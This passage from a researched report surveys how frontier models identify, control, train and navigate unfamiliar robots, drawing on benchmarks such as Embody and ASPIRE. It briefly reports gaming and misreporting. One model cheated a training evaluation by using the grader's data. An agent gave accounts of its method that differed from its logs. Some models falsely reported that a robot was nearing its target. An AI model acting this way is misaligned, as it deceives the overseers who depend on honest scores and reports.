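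LocoFormer can use information from up to about 18 seconds back, whereas earlier walking policies typically used a few hundred milliseconds of history. Its memory also persists after a fall, so one failed attempt can inform the next. Each step also serves as a test command, without anyone fitting an explicit model of how the robot responds. The policy's internal activity settles into a different pattern for each body within about five seconds.

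Liu and colleagues tested it on simulated versions of ten commercial and research robots that it had not trained on, with 1,000 rough-terrain trials for each. The score was the average progress towards a goal, from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score on ten robots |
|---|---|
| LocoFormer at once | 0.96 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 |
| Policy given the body's measurements but a short memory | 0.78 |
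| Policies trained separately for each robot | 0.99 |

The third row is relevant to undocumented machines because a few seconds of remembered experience helped more on these robots than a description of the body did. The comparison doesn't fully isolate this effect, though, because the policy with the description also differed in its memory.

On physical robots, the researchers locked a knee of a walking Go2, and the policy had it walking on the other three legs after two or three seconds. When they cut off the lower legs of a robot, it stepped in place for seven or eight seconds, then learned to move forward with large swings of its thighs. The policy also coped with stilts and with wheels that suddenly stopped working. In the hardest test, a robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors failed at first but walked stably on the third try. These are demonstrations without success rates,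 and the robot must be able to survive falls while it learns.

What the three methods need differs a great deal:

| Method | Supplied in advance | Experience on the new body |
|---|---|---|
| Self-models | A simulator and a set of limbs to arrange | 16 chosen movements |
| Jacobian fields | Twelve calibrated cameras and safe command ranges | Two to three hours of random commands |
| LocoFormer | Training on about 100,000 simulated robots and a shared list of joints | Seconds of walking, sometimes with falls |

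LocoFormer needs the least experience with the new body, partly because its training used about 500 times as much computing as training a policy for one robot. It also requires every motor to have a place in the shared list of joints. Somebody has to assign the left knee to the left-knee slot, so the policy doesn't solve the two-wheeled robot's wiring problem. It wouldn't help with a crane or a submarine either.

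### What general-purpose models can do

A frontier model has already been trained on text about motors, friction and control theory, and it can write the code that fits a response model. In early 2026, an aerospace engineer tested whether this was enough to control an unknown simulated system. Agents had 450 seconds and 15 attempts to write a controller that would bring the system to any target. The scoring required the controller to respond quickly, overshoot by less than 25%, keep the error below 1% under a constant disturbance, and leave some margin against instability.

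All the models settled on a PID controller, a standard design that sets each command from the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The difficulty was choosing the three constants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often misjudged the type of system and tried constants one at a time. The Claude 4.6 models quickly formed a hypothesis and ran large, targeted searches. Across this task and three others on drone software, Claude's success rate rose from about 20% to about 60% in three months.

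The engineer concluded that a model could unpack an unknown drone and learn its behaviour by experiment. But the black box was software, so a bad guess used up an attempt without damaging any hardware. An agent can also find good PID constants by searching, without understanding the system well enough to predict its other behaviour. The models tested are also out of date. By October 2026, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) had described GPT-6 Astra using a cheap robot arm to paint the Golden Gate Bridge, with excellent results after five iterations.

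ASPIRE is a better test of whether a model can recover a real machine's behaviour from data. Derner and colleagues gave GPT-6.1 Sol 90 seconds of recordings from the TurtleBot and let it choose its own method. In half the runs, the agent got a description of the robot. In the other half, which the researchers call blind, they removed the description and units and replaced the signal names with labels such as x1 and x2. The agent then had to predict one coordinate of the robot's position over five seconds from the commands alone.

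The agent's average error was 4.3 centimetres with the description and 4.0 centimetres without it. PySR, an established program that searches for equations, averaged 5.0 centimetres at its default settings. With the description, the agent used the textbook equations for a wheeled vehicle and fitted two numbers. In a typical run, it found that the robot reached about 85% of the commanded forward speed and 76% of the commanded turning rate. In three of the five runs without the description, it found the same kind of equations from the data alone. This is fairly strong evidence that a frontier model doesn't need to recognise a machine to work out how it responds. Each run on the three machines in the study cost between one and four dollars.

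Low error did not guarantee a sensible response model, though. Another machine was a motor-driven disc with an off-centre weight and a friction pad. The blind runs predicted its motion about as well as the other runs did, but all five recommended response models implied that the disc, hanging at rest with the motor off, would start moving by itself. The test recordings contained little motion near rest, so this mistake barely affected the scores, but it would have caused problems for a controller that had to hold the disc still.

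The agent's explanations also needed checking. In nine of the 30 runs, its account of how it arrived at the equations differed from the logs on one point. The agent had also proposed a dead zone, a range of small turning commands that produce no motion. When a user asked for evidence, it found that only 5 of the 450 samples fell inside that range and withdrew the idea.

Piga and Forgione (2026), in *ASIA*, found similar skill with a harder machine. They had Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, use recordings of real flights to search for a response model of a palm-sized drone with four propellers. Within three rounds, the agent matched the best result of a 30-round random search. Its main idea was to have a neural network predict only the changes in speed and rotation, and to calculate position and tilt from those. But this machine was documented, since the agent had a written description of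 the drone's physics and suggestions about which approaches to try.

### Who chooses the test commands

In both studies, people had already run the experiments. They chose which commands to send, avoided damaging the machine, labelled the commands and measurements, and made sure the recordings covered a useful range. On an undocumented robot, running the experiments is the risky part. Derner and colleagues plan to have their agent suggest which data to collect next, but a person would still collect it.

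Researchers have begun to test how well models choose experiments, though mostly away from robots. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a language model has up to five rounds of simulated chemistry experiments to identify which of 20 reaction mechanisms is at work. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes an agent that chooses experiments on unknown systems by how well they would distinguish between its competing explanations, a method close to that of Bongard and colleagues. The agent is scored on how well it predicts the results of new experiments rather than on whether it finds the true mechanism, because different mechanisms can produce nearly the same behaviour. For example, the crossed and uncrossed wires produce the same behaviour if only (1, 1) is ever sent.

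Some agents explore on robots, but with low-level control already in place. The agent in *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) learns tasks by trial on physical machines and saves the programs that work. When a saved program can't handle a situation, it raises an error labelled "Unsure" and returns control to the agent, which revises the code, a practical way of updating when predictions fail. Because the researchers supplied the control interfaces and low-level controllers, the agent was learning more about tasks and objects than about an unknown robot body.

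*Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) describes a simulated football task in which a frontier model wrote a simulator for the robot it had to control. The model learned from the simulator that the robot would fall over, so it designed a kick that would hit the ball as the robot fell. It used the simulator as engineers use a response model, to find out what the machine could not do and plan around it.

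Memory may limit this kind of learning. Berman and colleagues found that newer Claude models did better on simple control tasks, usually because they improved more after failed attempts rather than because their first attempts were better. But when the researchers deleted most of the earlier interaction from tasks with a robot arm, only one model got significantly worse. The models were adapting to the last few steps and making little use of older ones. Working out how a machine responds depends on old evidence, because the only test that ran the left motor alone may have been an hour ago. An agent can work around this by saving every measurement to a file and using code to fit a model to all the data, which suits coding agents well.

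### Disguised, rewired and altered robots

No published study from 2026 appears to have given a frontier model a deliberately rewired or disguised physical robot and measured whether the model could work out the controls. This is the least tested part of how models handle unfamiliar hardware. The nearest substitutes are the blind recordings in ASPIRE, the simulated black box, and the patrol task in which Berman and colleagues silently corrupted a robot dog's commands. Each lacks an important element of such a test, whether choosing the tests, physical risk or unknown wiring.

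Anecdotes suggest that coding agents can help people work out how to control undocumented devices. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, keeps hearing from people whose agents have reverse-engineered devices in their homes. In *reverse engineering xiaomi jimny ble protocol* (2026), a hobbyist describes decoding the Bluetooth messages that control a toy car, with some help from Claude Code. These people were mostly discovering which messages a device accepts. Once the toy car accepts a "forward" message, its behaviour is simple enough that nobody needs to fit equations to it. For a robot arm with an unlabelled interface, an agent would have to both discover the messages and model how the arm moves in response.

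Even the meaning of a number in a command can be uncertain. A command of 0.5 might tell a joint to go to an angle of 0.5 radians or to move by 0.5 radians from its current position. In *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026), researchers rewrote the same commands from one convention to the other and gave them to neural networks that predict what a robot's camera will see next. The networks became 2.6 to 13.4 times worse at picking out the correct future image. These networks are specialised, and a coding agent could test the two conventions with a couple of small movements, but it would first have to suspect that it had the wrong convention.

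Altered robots raise the same difficulty. The survey *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026) notes that a robot's body can change without any explicit signal. An agent whose predictions have become worse still has to determine whether the cause is the body, the floor or the camera.

Describing a robot in writing takes less work than having a model learn how it responds, so developers have good reason to prefer it. The system in *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), like Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard, relies on a written description. It covers details such as where the robot's cameras are and which motions its base cannot perform. Replacing the description adapts the same software to another robot. This is sensible for commercial robots, but it means ordinary product development will produce little evidence about how models handle machines nobody has described.

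A direct test would be inexpensive. Researchers could take a small wheeled robot or a low-cost arm, shuffle its motor channels, reverse some of the signs, add a delay and change the length of one part. The agent would get the raw connection, a camera and a limited number of commands. The researchers could then measure how many commands it used, how accurately it predicted new movements, and how often someone had to shut the robot off.

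## Setting motor torques, writing controllers and training policies

On a legged robot, every joint needs a new command dozens of times a second. A frontier model can supply these commands itself by choosing each torque, writing a program that computes the torques, or training a policy by reinforcement learning. The models researchers tested in the first half of 2026 mostly failed at choosing torques. They did much better when they wrote programs, and the strongest could also train policies for robot dogs.

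### Three ways to hold up a knee

Suppose a robot dog's knee has to supply 9 newton-metres to support its share of the body's weight. A model that chooses torques sends a command for 9 newton-metres, and the motor applies that torque until the next command arrives. If someone bumps the robot and the knee bends a little, the weight acts further from the joint, so supporting it takes more torque. The motor still applies only 9 newton-metres, so the knee keeps bending until the model commands a larger torque.

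A joint controller can react to a bump without a new command because it keeps recalculating the torque as Kp times the gap to a target angle, minus Kd times the joint's velocity. With Kp at 30 and Kd at 1, a motionless knee 0.3 radians short of its target gets a torque of 30 × 0.3, or 9 newton-metres. If a bump widens the gap to 0.4 radians and leaves the knee moving away from the target at 2 radians per second, the first term rises to 12 and the second adds 2, for a torque of 14 newton-metres. The extra 5 newton-metres push the knee back. As it swings towards the target, the second term changes sign and slows it down.

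A model can write this rule in one line of code. Choosing the targets is harder, because a robot dog has twelve joints, and the right angle for each depends on how the body is tilting and which feet are on the ground. A written controller needs explicit rules for this, such as extending the left legs when the body tips to the left. It also has to stay within the motors' limits. *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) simulates Barkour, a Google robot dog whose joints each supply at most 18 newton-metres. With Kp at 30, a gap of 0.6 radians is enough to reach that limit.

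A model that sets up reinforcement learning describes what counts as good walking instead of writing such rules or specifying angles itself. Training then finds the joint angles that meet that description.

### Reaction time

A legged robot's joints need about 83 commands a second, or one every 12 milliseconds. Without extended reasoning, the models that Berman and colleagues tested produced 0.2 to 0.4 commands a second, or one every 2.5 to 5 seconds, which is roughly 200 to 400 times too slow.

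A rough calculation shows what happens while the robot waits. Treat a humanoid as a rigid pole with its centre of mass 0.7 metres above its ankles. If it starts at rest with a slight lean, the lean soon grows like this:

lean after t seconds ≈ ½ × starting lean × e^(t/T), where T = √(0.7/9.8) ≈ 0.27 seconds

The robot's lean grows from 1 degree to 45 degrees in about 1.2 seconds, so the robot is on the floor before the model's second command arrives. A controller that sends 83 commands a second can correct the lean about 100 times in that period.

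Models reply more slowly when they process images or do more reasoning. Replies usually took 5 to 15 seconds with one or two images. At a high reasoning setting, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds, and sometimes up to three minutes.

Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while the model chose each action for the legged robots and the simple machines, because models respond too slowly to control them in real time. Two seconds of balancing takes 166 commands at the real-time rate, and a model would need 7 to 14 minutes to produce them. The tests of direct control therefore show how well models choose forces with unlimited time. The same models would do far worse on a physical robot, which can't be paused while it is falling.

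Written code avoids the delay because the model writes it before the robot moves. The finished program then turns sensor readings into actions without calling the model. A trained policy is fast for the same reason. The policies in these tests could have at most 200,000 parameters, so producing one action takes at most roughly 400,000 multiplications and additions. A processor that does a billion of them a second finishes in 0.4 milliseconds, well within the 12 milliseconds available. But the model has to anticipate what the robot will encounter. If the robot steps onto ice, the program follows its existing rules, and the model can change them only seconds later.

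A fixed arm can wait for the next command while its joint controllers hold it in place, so the researchers didn't pause the simulator for the arm. Delay would still matter if the arm had to catch something or pour a drink, but much laboratory and factory work involves objects that stay still.

### The Embody tests

Berman and colleagues ran their benchmark suite, Embody, on twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Moonshot and Alibaba, using the same prompts for every model. The simulated bodies included a pendulum, a one-legged hopper, the TwinFlipper pinball table, the Unitree Go2 robot dog, the Unitree G1 humanoid and a Franka Panda arm. Most models got 35 trials in each setting, and 200 on the arm.

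The strongest model, Claude Mythos Preview, scored 0.389 overall, more than three times the 0.115 scored by the weakest, Claude Opus 4. The overall score is a normalised average over all the bodies and tasks except the navigation tests. It includes tasks in which the model supervised a trained VLA on the arm, so part of the gain comes from better use of a policy the model did not train. The separate results are a better measure of low-level control.

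| Body | Choosing each action | Writing a program | Training a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and hopper | Slow improvement | Clear improvement in newer models | Usually worse than writing a program |
| TwinFlipper | Poor for every model | Clear improvement in newer models | Only GPT-5.4 was consistently competent |
| Go2 robot dog | Opus 4.6 balanced it but couldn't stand it up | Several models balanced it for nearly two seconds | Newer models could often stand it up |
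| G1 humanoid | No model stood it up | No model stood it up, though balancing improved | No model stood it up |
| Panda arm | 0 to 5.5% of tasks completed | Not tested | Not tested |

In the first column, the model set forces or torques on the legged robots and simple machines, but on the arm it specified how far the gripper should move and turn, and other software calculated the joint movements.

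### Pinball and the value of a second try

The score in TwinFlipper is the total time the ball spends above a certain height without touching anything, before it drops past the flippers.

Gentle bounces can keep the ball up longer than the obvious strategy of hitting it as hard as possible, because a hard hit makes the ball's return difficult to predict. Suppose a hard hit keeps the ball up for three seconds and the model catches it half the time, so it gets two flights on average, or six seconds. A gentle bounce that lasts one second and succeeds 95% of the time gives an average of twenty flights, or twenty seconds. A good player therefore has to control the ball's speed and position over many bounces, and small errors grow from one bounce to the next.

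No model did this well by choosing the flipper forces one step at a time. When the models wrote programs, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 did better than Opus 4 and 4.1. No model had seen the game before, so this gain can't come from a memorised solution, though general knowledge about controllers surely helped.

GPT-5.4 was the only model that consistently trained a good TwinFlipper policy, even though it played the game rather poorly when setting motor torques directly or writing a controller. Describing a goal and managing a training run seem to be partly separate skills from writing a controller, but the evidence is limited because it comes from one game and 35 trials.

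The newer Claude models' lead came mainly from retries. On TwinFlipper and the pendulum, first attempts were on average about equally good across models, with the two oldest Claude models very slightly ahead. Mythos Preview was an exception on the pendulum, where many of its first attempts worked.

Retrying a task on a physical humanoid, unlike in a simulator, may break a gearbox. The gains from retries will carry over to such robots only if the model can make its mistakes in a simulator first, or if the robot can withstand them.

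### Standing and balancing

The researchers tested whether a model could keep the Go2 balanced from an upright start and whether it could get the robot to stand up from a collapsed position. They had tried harder tasks first, but these were generally too difficult for any model.

Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview wrote programs that set the motor torques and kept the robot balanced for nearly two seconds, which Berman and colleagues considered long enough to demonstrate stable balance. An uncontrolled robot collapses sooner, so the programs clearly helped, but two seconds is too short to reveal a slow drift or how the robot responds to a push. Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5.4 wrote similarly good programs but did much worse when they had to command the motors directly, apparently because they could not carry out a balancing rule step by step.

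The results also depended on a favorable starting position. When the robot could start on its back, Opus 4.6 never got it to its feet. The researchers reset the simulation between balancing attempts, and only a few models ever balanced the robot robustly on the first attempt.

The G1 humanoid has more than twice as many joints as the Go2 and a smaller base to stand on. No model stood it up from the floor with any method. A model with an 8% chance of success would fail 35 times in a row about once in twenty sets of trials, so one model's failures wouldn't rule out an occasional success, but failure by every model is much stronger evidence that they can't do it. Models did get better at balancing a humanoid that was already upright between Opus 4 and Opus 4.7. In one recorded run, a program by Opus 4.6 kept the robot on its feet while its torso slowly twisted to one side, whereas the robot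 collapsed when it received no commands.

### Moving the arm directly

The arm tasks came from LIBERO, a benchmark of simulated household jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. After each movement, the model received pictures and the gripper's force-sensor readings. It never received the objects' coordinates, so it had to find the plate in the pictures and judge its distance.

Mythos Preview had the highest completion rate, 5.5% (11 of 200 trials), and many models completed none. With so few successes, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. Models also made partial progress that these rates don't measure. Opus 4.6 was much more likely than Opus 4 or 4.1 to reach the right object, touch it and grasp it. It also touched and grasped objects more often than Mythos Preview, but Mythos Preview finished more tasks because it made fewer mistakes.

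A tool for measuring distances in the camera image raised the success rate severalfold, so much of the difficulty was in seeing. The result is also out of date. In October 2026, Williams described a general model, GPT-6 Astra, painting a bridge with a cheap robot arm, doing detailed work by correcting itself over several rounds. Slow replies hardly matter for this kind of task, so a better model can be expected to help most there.

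### More reasoning rarely helped

More time to think made little difference in most of the low-level tests, though it should help if models fail because they work out the physics badly. On the simple machines, newer models did worse with more reasoning time, perhaps because they wrote overcomplicated programs for simple jobs. On the legged robots, only GPT-5.4 benefited significantly. The Claude models moved the arm about equally well at every reasoning setting, while results for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 changed noticeably. Many of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

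Berman and colleagues suggest that long planning interferes with quick, reactive control. Slowness alone can't explain the results on legged robots and simple machines, because the simulator paused while the model reasoned. More likely, the model lacks information that reasoning can't supply. If it has misjudged how hard a foot is pressing on the floor, it will reason from the wrong number however long it thinks. On a physical robot, longer reasoning would also delay the robot's actions, so there is even less reason to use it.

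### Training a policy under a time limit

In Embody's training tests, each model got a graphics processor and could define the reward, the network and the training schedule. Models had an hour and a half for the simple machines and four hours for the legged robots. GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview trained the best policies for legged robots, and Claude models improved from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 and again to Mythos Preview. On the simple machines, nearly all models still did worse by training a policy than by writing a program.

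The training software used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes the policy in small steps so that one misleading batch of experience can't ruin it. Its default settings discount later rewards by 1% for each step. At 83 steps a second, a reward that arrives 1.2 seconds (100 steps) later therefore counts for only 37% (0.99¹⁰⁰) as much as an immediate one. A robot that has to crouch for a while before it can stand may need a different discount, which the model could set if it recognized that the default was the problem.

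The tests also restricted training. By default, the models could train on up to 32 copies of the robot at once, and a single training run could use at most a third of the session. Most large runs in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) used 4,096 copies. Experienced engineers would also have struggled to train a humanoid with 32, so the failures on the G1 are weaker evidence about the models' judgement than the failures with written programs.

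Results are more favourable in Anthropic's own release tests, which include a task where a model trains a simulated four-legged robot within a limited budget. One version omits the training settings, or hyperparameters, and another omits the reward function. The threshold is a score of 12, which Anthropic says represents about four hours of human work. Opus 4.5 reached 19.48 without the settings and 19.16 without the reward function, and its median score passed the threshold in both versions.

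Scores without the settings then rose further. Anthropic reported 20.96 for Opus 4.6 and 30.87 for Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Opus 4.7 scored 24.73 and Mythos 5 scored 29.54. Each figure is the model's highest score, so the small drop from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5 means little. Anthropic gave a human equivalent only for the threshold, so a score of 30 can't be read as ten hours of work.

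These results show that frontier models can train a four-legged robot in simulation better than the reference level. However, Anthropic reported Opus 4.5's results only on the easy versions of the task, and there are many published examples of training such robots. Mythos Preview also found ways to cheat on two other tasks in the suite, in one case by training on the data that the grader used. Anthropic excluded the flawed trials and had people check the top scores. By June, recent models had passed the top human thresholds on all but one of the tasks, so the suite could no longer show that a model lacked the skills. The table of contents in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, no longer lists the suite.

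### Writing the reward

A model's understanding of walking enters the training through the reward, and small mistakes in the reward have large effects. Suppose a reward gives points for matching the commanded speed and subtracts points for wobbling. Early in training, a clumsy gait earns 0.4 points a second and loses 0.6, a net −0.2 points a second, or −4 over twenty seconds. A robot that falls over after one second, which ends the trial, loses only 0.2. Training will then favour falling over. If standing still earns 0.1 points a second because the commanded speed is close to zero, the policy may learn to stand still instead.

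For several years, researchers have used language models to write rewards. Khandelwal and Gupta cite an earlier system, Eureka, whose reward programs matched or beat human-designed ones for robot hands and walking. But *MAPL* (2026), a paper on training walking robots from preferences, notes that models have a limited grasp of numerical reward values, so their rewards still need repeated revision and a lot of manual tuning on complex tasks.

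Atasever and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by not asking models for numbers. GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 each wrote rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic, such as "over the last few steps, the robot's speed stays within some margin of the command". The researchers set each margin using recordings of policies that already walked well. They discarded any rule that these expert policies broke more than half the time.

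Each rule contributes its safety margin to the reward. If the allowed speed error is 0.2 metres per second, the margin is +0.05 when the largest recent error is 0.15, and −0.1 when it is 0.3. The worst recent moment determines the margin, so a policy can't make up for a stumble by walking well before and after it.

The researchers compared these rewards with reward code that GPT-5.5 wrote directly, using a method called Text2Reward. They tested each trained policy at nine speeds from 0.3 to 2.1 metres per second, with 20 trials at each speed. The robot could use any gait in one setting, but had to use different gaits at low, medium and high speeds in the other.

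| Source of the reward | Free choice of gait | Required gaits |
|---|---|---|
| Rules by GPT-5.5 | Kept to every speed | Missed the speed at 1.9 m/s and above |
| Rules by Qwen 3.6 | Failed at 1.6 m/s and above | Kept to every speed |
| Reward code by GPT-5.5 | Kept to every speed | Fell in every trial at 1.9 m/s and above |

Neither model was better in both settings, nor was either way of writing the reward. Human-written rules were the most consistent when the gaits were fixed. The policies based on Qwen's rules kept to every speed but used the wrong gait at several of the lower speeds.

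The two policies in the middle column that kept to every speed had learned a bounding gait and used it all the time, even at 0.3 metres per second, a slow stroll. The robot's legs moved rapidly and its body bounced up and down, but it still scored 100% because the score measured only average speed. An agent that reads only the numbers would keep this gait, though a person watching the video would reject it at once.

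### Running a whole training project

After writing a reward, engineers usually train a policy, look at what went wrong, change something and train again, often for weeks. Khandelwal and Gupta had Claude do most of this work for a simulated robot dog with 12 joints. A person gave broad directions, such as to consult public examples. Claude edited the code, started the runs on four graphics processors, stopped those that hung and chose what to try next. It ran more than 70 experiments in 14 rounds.

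The early runs barely made progress across rough ground. Many also froze, and changing the number of simulated robots only delayed the freezes. Claude changed the terrain in controlled steps and traced the freezes to ground with boxes and stairs. It then copied four reward terms from a public project, including one for moving diagonal legs together. Its first settings penalised mistakes so heavily that the robot fell immediately in every trial. Milder penalties and stronger rewards for tracking the commanded speed worked.

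In the best run, the robot lasted to the time limit in 97% of trials, with a speed error of 0.263. Claude reproduced the result five times, and two more rounds of experiments did not improve on it. This is good evidence that an agent can keep a long training project going and fix much of what breaks.

The study's average reward rose about sixteenfold by the eighth round, but Claude was changing the reward's terms during that period, so early and late values aren't comparable. Claude also dealt with the simulator's freezes by switching to smoother ground without boxes or stairs. This was a sensible fix, but it made the robot's task easier. Speed error is a better measure because its definition doesn't depend on the reward. It also showed that robots trained with a rival method survived most trials by standing still.

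Both studies measured walking in simulation, on robots that had already been modeled in the simulator. Atasever and colleagues also needed recordings of policies that could already walk. A new or altered robot has no such recordings, and its simulator may have the wrong masses or motor strengths. Before starting the kind of training that models now do well, an agent would have to measure the robot, correct the simulator and write the reward without an expert to copy.

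## Seeing the surroundings and tracking the robot's position

A trained gait policy keeps a robot dog on its feet, but other software has to choose where it goes. That software must work out what is around the robot, where the robot is and which way it faces. Frontier models are often bad at this, even when the robot already walks or flies well.

### Maps, position and drift

The simplest way to track position is dead reckoning, in which software starts from a known point and adds up the robot's movements. If the robot moves a distance d while facing at an angle θ, then:

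x(new) = x(old) + d × cos θ

y(new) = y(old) + d × sin θ

An error in heading usually does more harm than an error in distance. A robot that covers 2% less ground than its software assumes will finish a 20-metre walk 0.4 metres short, but on course. A robot whose heading is wrong by 5 degrees will finish about 1.7 metres to one side (20 × sin 5°), which is enough to miss a doorway. It then starts the next stretch from the wrong place with the same heading error.

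The heading error can also grow as the robot walks. Suppose a robot that should walk straight turns another half a degree to the left with every metre. After 20 metres it faces 10 degrees off course and is again about 1.7 metres to the left. After 40 metres it faces 20 degrees off course and is 6.9 metres to the left, so doubling the distance roughly quadruples the sideways error.

Dead reckoning provides no way to detect its own errors, so the software has to compare the robot's view with landmarks whose positions are known. Suppose a map shows a doorway 10 metres straight ahead, but the doorway appears 5 degrees to the left in the camera image. The robot may be facing 5 degrees too far to the right, or it may be facing the correct way but standing 0.9 metres too far to the right. The software can tell which by checking a more distant landmark. A window 40 metres ahead would also appear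 5 degrees to the left if the heading were wrong, but only about 1 degree to the left if the position were wrong. If the robot had a compass to measure its heading, the software would need only the doorway.

In a new building, the robot first has to make a map. Software builds a point cloud from lidar readings or from points it matches between video frames. It can then slice the cloud at the robot's height and mark each square of a floor grid as free or blocked. Placing the points correctly requires the sensor's position, but estimating that position requires the map, so the software estimates both together. This method is called simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM). When the robot returns to a spot it has seen before, the software can measure how far its position estimate has drifted and correct the whole route.

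A path planner then widens every obstacle on the grid by half the robot's width, plus a margin, and searches for the shortest path through free squares to the goal. The robot follows the path in short stretches, checking its position and correcting its course after each one. If a wall is missing from the map, the planner may send the robot into it.

Standard algorithms exist for all of these steps. A frontier model can write software that uses them, or it can skip them and steer by looking at one camera image after another.

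### An early test with a ready-made map

In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Andon Labs had language models use a robot vacuum cleaner to run household errands, including a request to "pass the butter". The robot made a map by SLAM, so the models did not have to build one. They could view the map with a grid drawn over it and send the robot to any coordinates on it. They could also drive the robot a set distance or turn it by a set angle, and they received photos before, during and after each movement.

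The best models scored 40%, while people who steered the robot through the same tools averaged 95%. Even with a finished map and a working navigation system, planning movements with several steps was among the models' weakest points. The score measures more than spatial skill, because the errands also involved exchanging messages with people. The models tested are more than a year old.

### Eleven navigation tasks

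The Embody benchmark suite, which also tested motor torques and controllers, includes navigation tasks for a simulated robot dog. The model sends walking speeds and turning rates to a ready-made gait policy and periodically receives an image from the robot's forward camera.

| Task | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Find the X | Walk 25 feet (7.6 metres) to a marked table from a random starting direction |
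| Visual search | Find a red sphere hidden in a 12-by-12-metre arena without wasting time |
| Colour sequence | Visit coloured circles in a given order |
| Return home | Follow markers along a winding path, then walk back after they vanish |
| Maze | Get through a maze without a map |
| Invisible walls | Reach a visible goal although unseen walls block the direct way |
| Obstacle course | Pass through gaps of different widths, which requires knowing the robot's size |
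| One-shot course | Plan every command in advance from a map of an L-shaped hallway, without a camera |
| Drift detection | Patrol four points while software silently corrupts the commands |
| Turn correction | Notice from an image that a turn fell short, and finish it |
| Explore and report | Explore an arena, then answer questions about its layout from memory |

Claude Mythos Preview had the best composite score, about 54 out of 100. Some tasks award points for partial progress, so the score isn't the percentage of tasks completed. Berman and colleagues concluded that models could manage simple navigation but reliably failed when they had to keep track of space for long or plan a route without feedback. They identified the main bottleneck as knowing where the robot is.

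Among the Claude models, scores jumped twice, first with Opus 4.5 and again with Mythos Preview. In between, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had composite scores close to that of Opus 4.5, but their strengths differed. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher than Opus 4.6 at correcting turns and 11 points higher at returning home, but it scored only 3% on the invisible walls, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6. Each model had about 100 trials per setting, or roughly nine per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

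More time to reason rarely helped models control joints, and it made little difference to the Opus models on the navigation tasks. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 at three very different reasoning settings, but Mythos Preview rose from 40 at a low setting to 54 at the highest. Reasoning may help more with navigation than with balancing because a model can keep a written record of where it has turned and how far it has walked.

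The one-shot course tests dead reckoning, since the model has to convert distances and angles on a map into commands and never sees the result. Most models struggled at first but improved with practice runs on the same hallway, and Mythos Preview did well after one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed a trial, even after 20 practice runs. They apparently learned one sequence of commands from the practice rather than how to plan a route.

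### Telling the model which way it faces

Berman and colleagues tried several aids to test whether the models lacked visual information or were failing to use it. A compass, which added the robot's heading in degrees to each camera image, helped navigation the most. It raised the composite score of every configuration they tested. Drawing a crosshair on the image or overlaying colours to show distance made little difference, and the colours slightly hurt the stronger models.

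Replacing the forward camera with a view from behind and above the robot raised Mythos Preview's score by 10.7 points and Opus 4.7's by 5.8, but lowered Opus 4.6's by 3.6. The new view helped most on tasks where a model had to track the robot's position over time. On a physical robot, this view would require a second camera that follows the robot.

A compass reading is much easier to provide. Legged robots already carry motion sensors that measure turning, and software can add up their measurements to estimate the heading. The simulator's compass was exact, but this estimate drifts slowly, and steel in a building can disturb a magnetic compass. The gain may therefore be smaller on a physical robot.

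A similar aid worked even better on the robot arm. The model could move a small red X across the image from the gripper's camera and find out which object was under it and how far away that object was. With this cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten household tasks rose from 6% to 32% (3 to 16 of 50 trials). Every other model also improved a lot. Depth maps and coloured outlines of the objects contained similar information but had almost no effect. The models could use distances given as numbers but mostly failed to extract them from a coloured picture.

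Newer models get more out of ordinary images. When Berman and colleagues replaced the arm's camera images with written descriptions by Gemini 3.1, older Claude models improved, so they had been reading the images poorly. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests they had been using spatial details that the descriptions left out.

### In a real office

The researchers repeated the first navigation task with a physical Go2. They placed the robot about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing it away from the table, and asked models to bring it within a metre of the table. The models generally turned the robot until the table was in view, then walked it towards the table. Most failures came from stopping too early. Older models also let the robot veer off course, and sometimes reported that it was getting closer to the table while it was walking away.

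Grok 4.1 Fast mistook the table's reflection in a glass door for the table and drove the robot quickly toward the door. Someone stopped the robot before it hit the glass. Lidar would not reliably prevent this mistake, because much of its laser light passes through glass.

In another run, Opus 4.6 steered using a crosshair in the centre of the image, which helped it notice that the robot was walking down a hallway at a slight angle. But it later reasoned that a small trash can was out of the way because it was to the left of the crosshair. The robot walked into the can, caught a leg on it and dragged it for a couple of metres. A path planner that widens obstacles by half the robot's width, to leave room for its body, would have avoided this.

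The researchers tried various kinds of supporting software on the office loop, but none got a model all the way round using only the camera. Some models walked the robot past the opening where it should have turned. Others turned the robot again too early, treating it as well into the next corridor before it had entered. Models that got the robot round a corner sometimes turned it too far or not far enough, then mistakenly sent it back the way it had come.

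A loop is an especially demanding test because the robot has to turn every corner correctly. Berman and colleagues ran too few physical trials to report success rates, but the failures resembled those in simulation.

### Software that builds its own map

In Project Pilot, models wrote the drone's mapping and navigation software instead of steering from images. The tests used Andon Labs' benchmark, Drone-Bench, which is separate from *DroneBench*, the source of the black-box control task. Anthropic helped plan the benchmark but did not have access to it.

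The 15 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Three of the benchmark's five sub-tasks, "Reconstruct", "Localize" and "Navigate", match the steps of ordinary robot navigation. "Reconstruct" turns videos of the office into a floor plan of obstacles. The other two sub-tasks, "Detect" and "Follow", concern the person the drone has to find.

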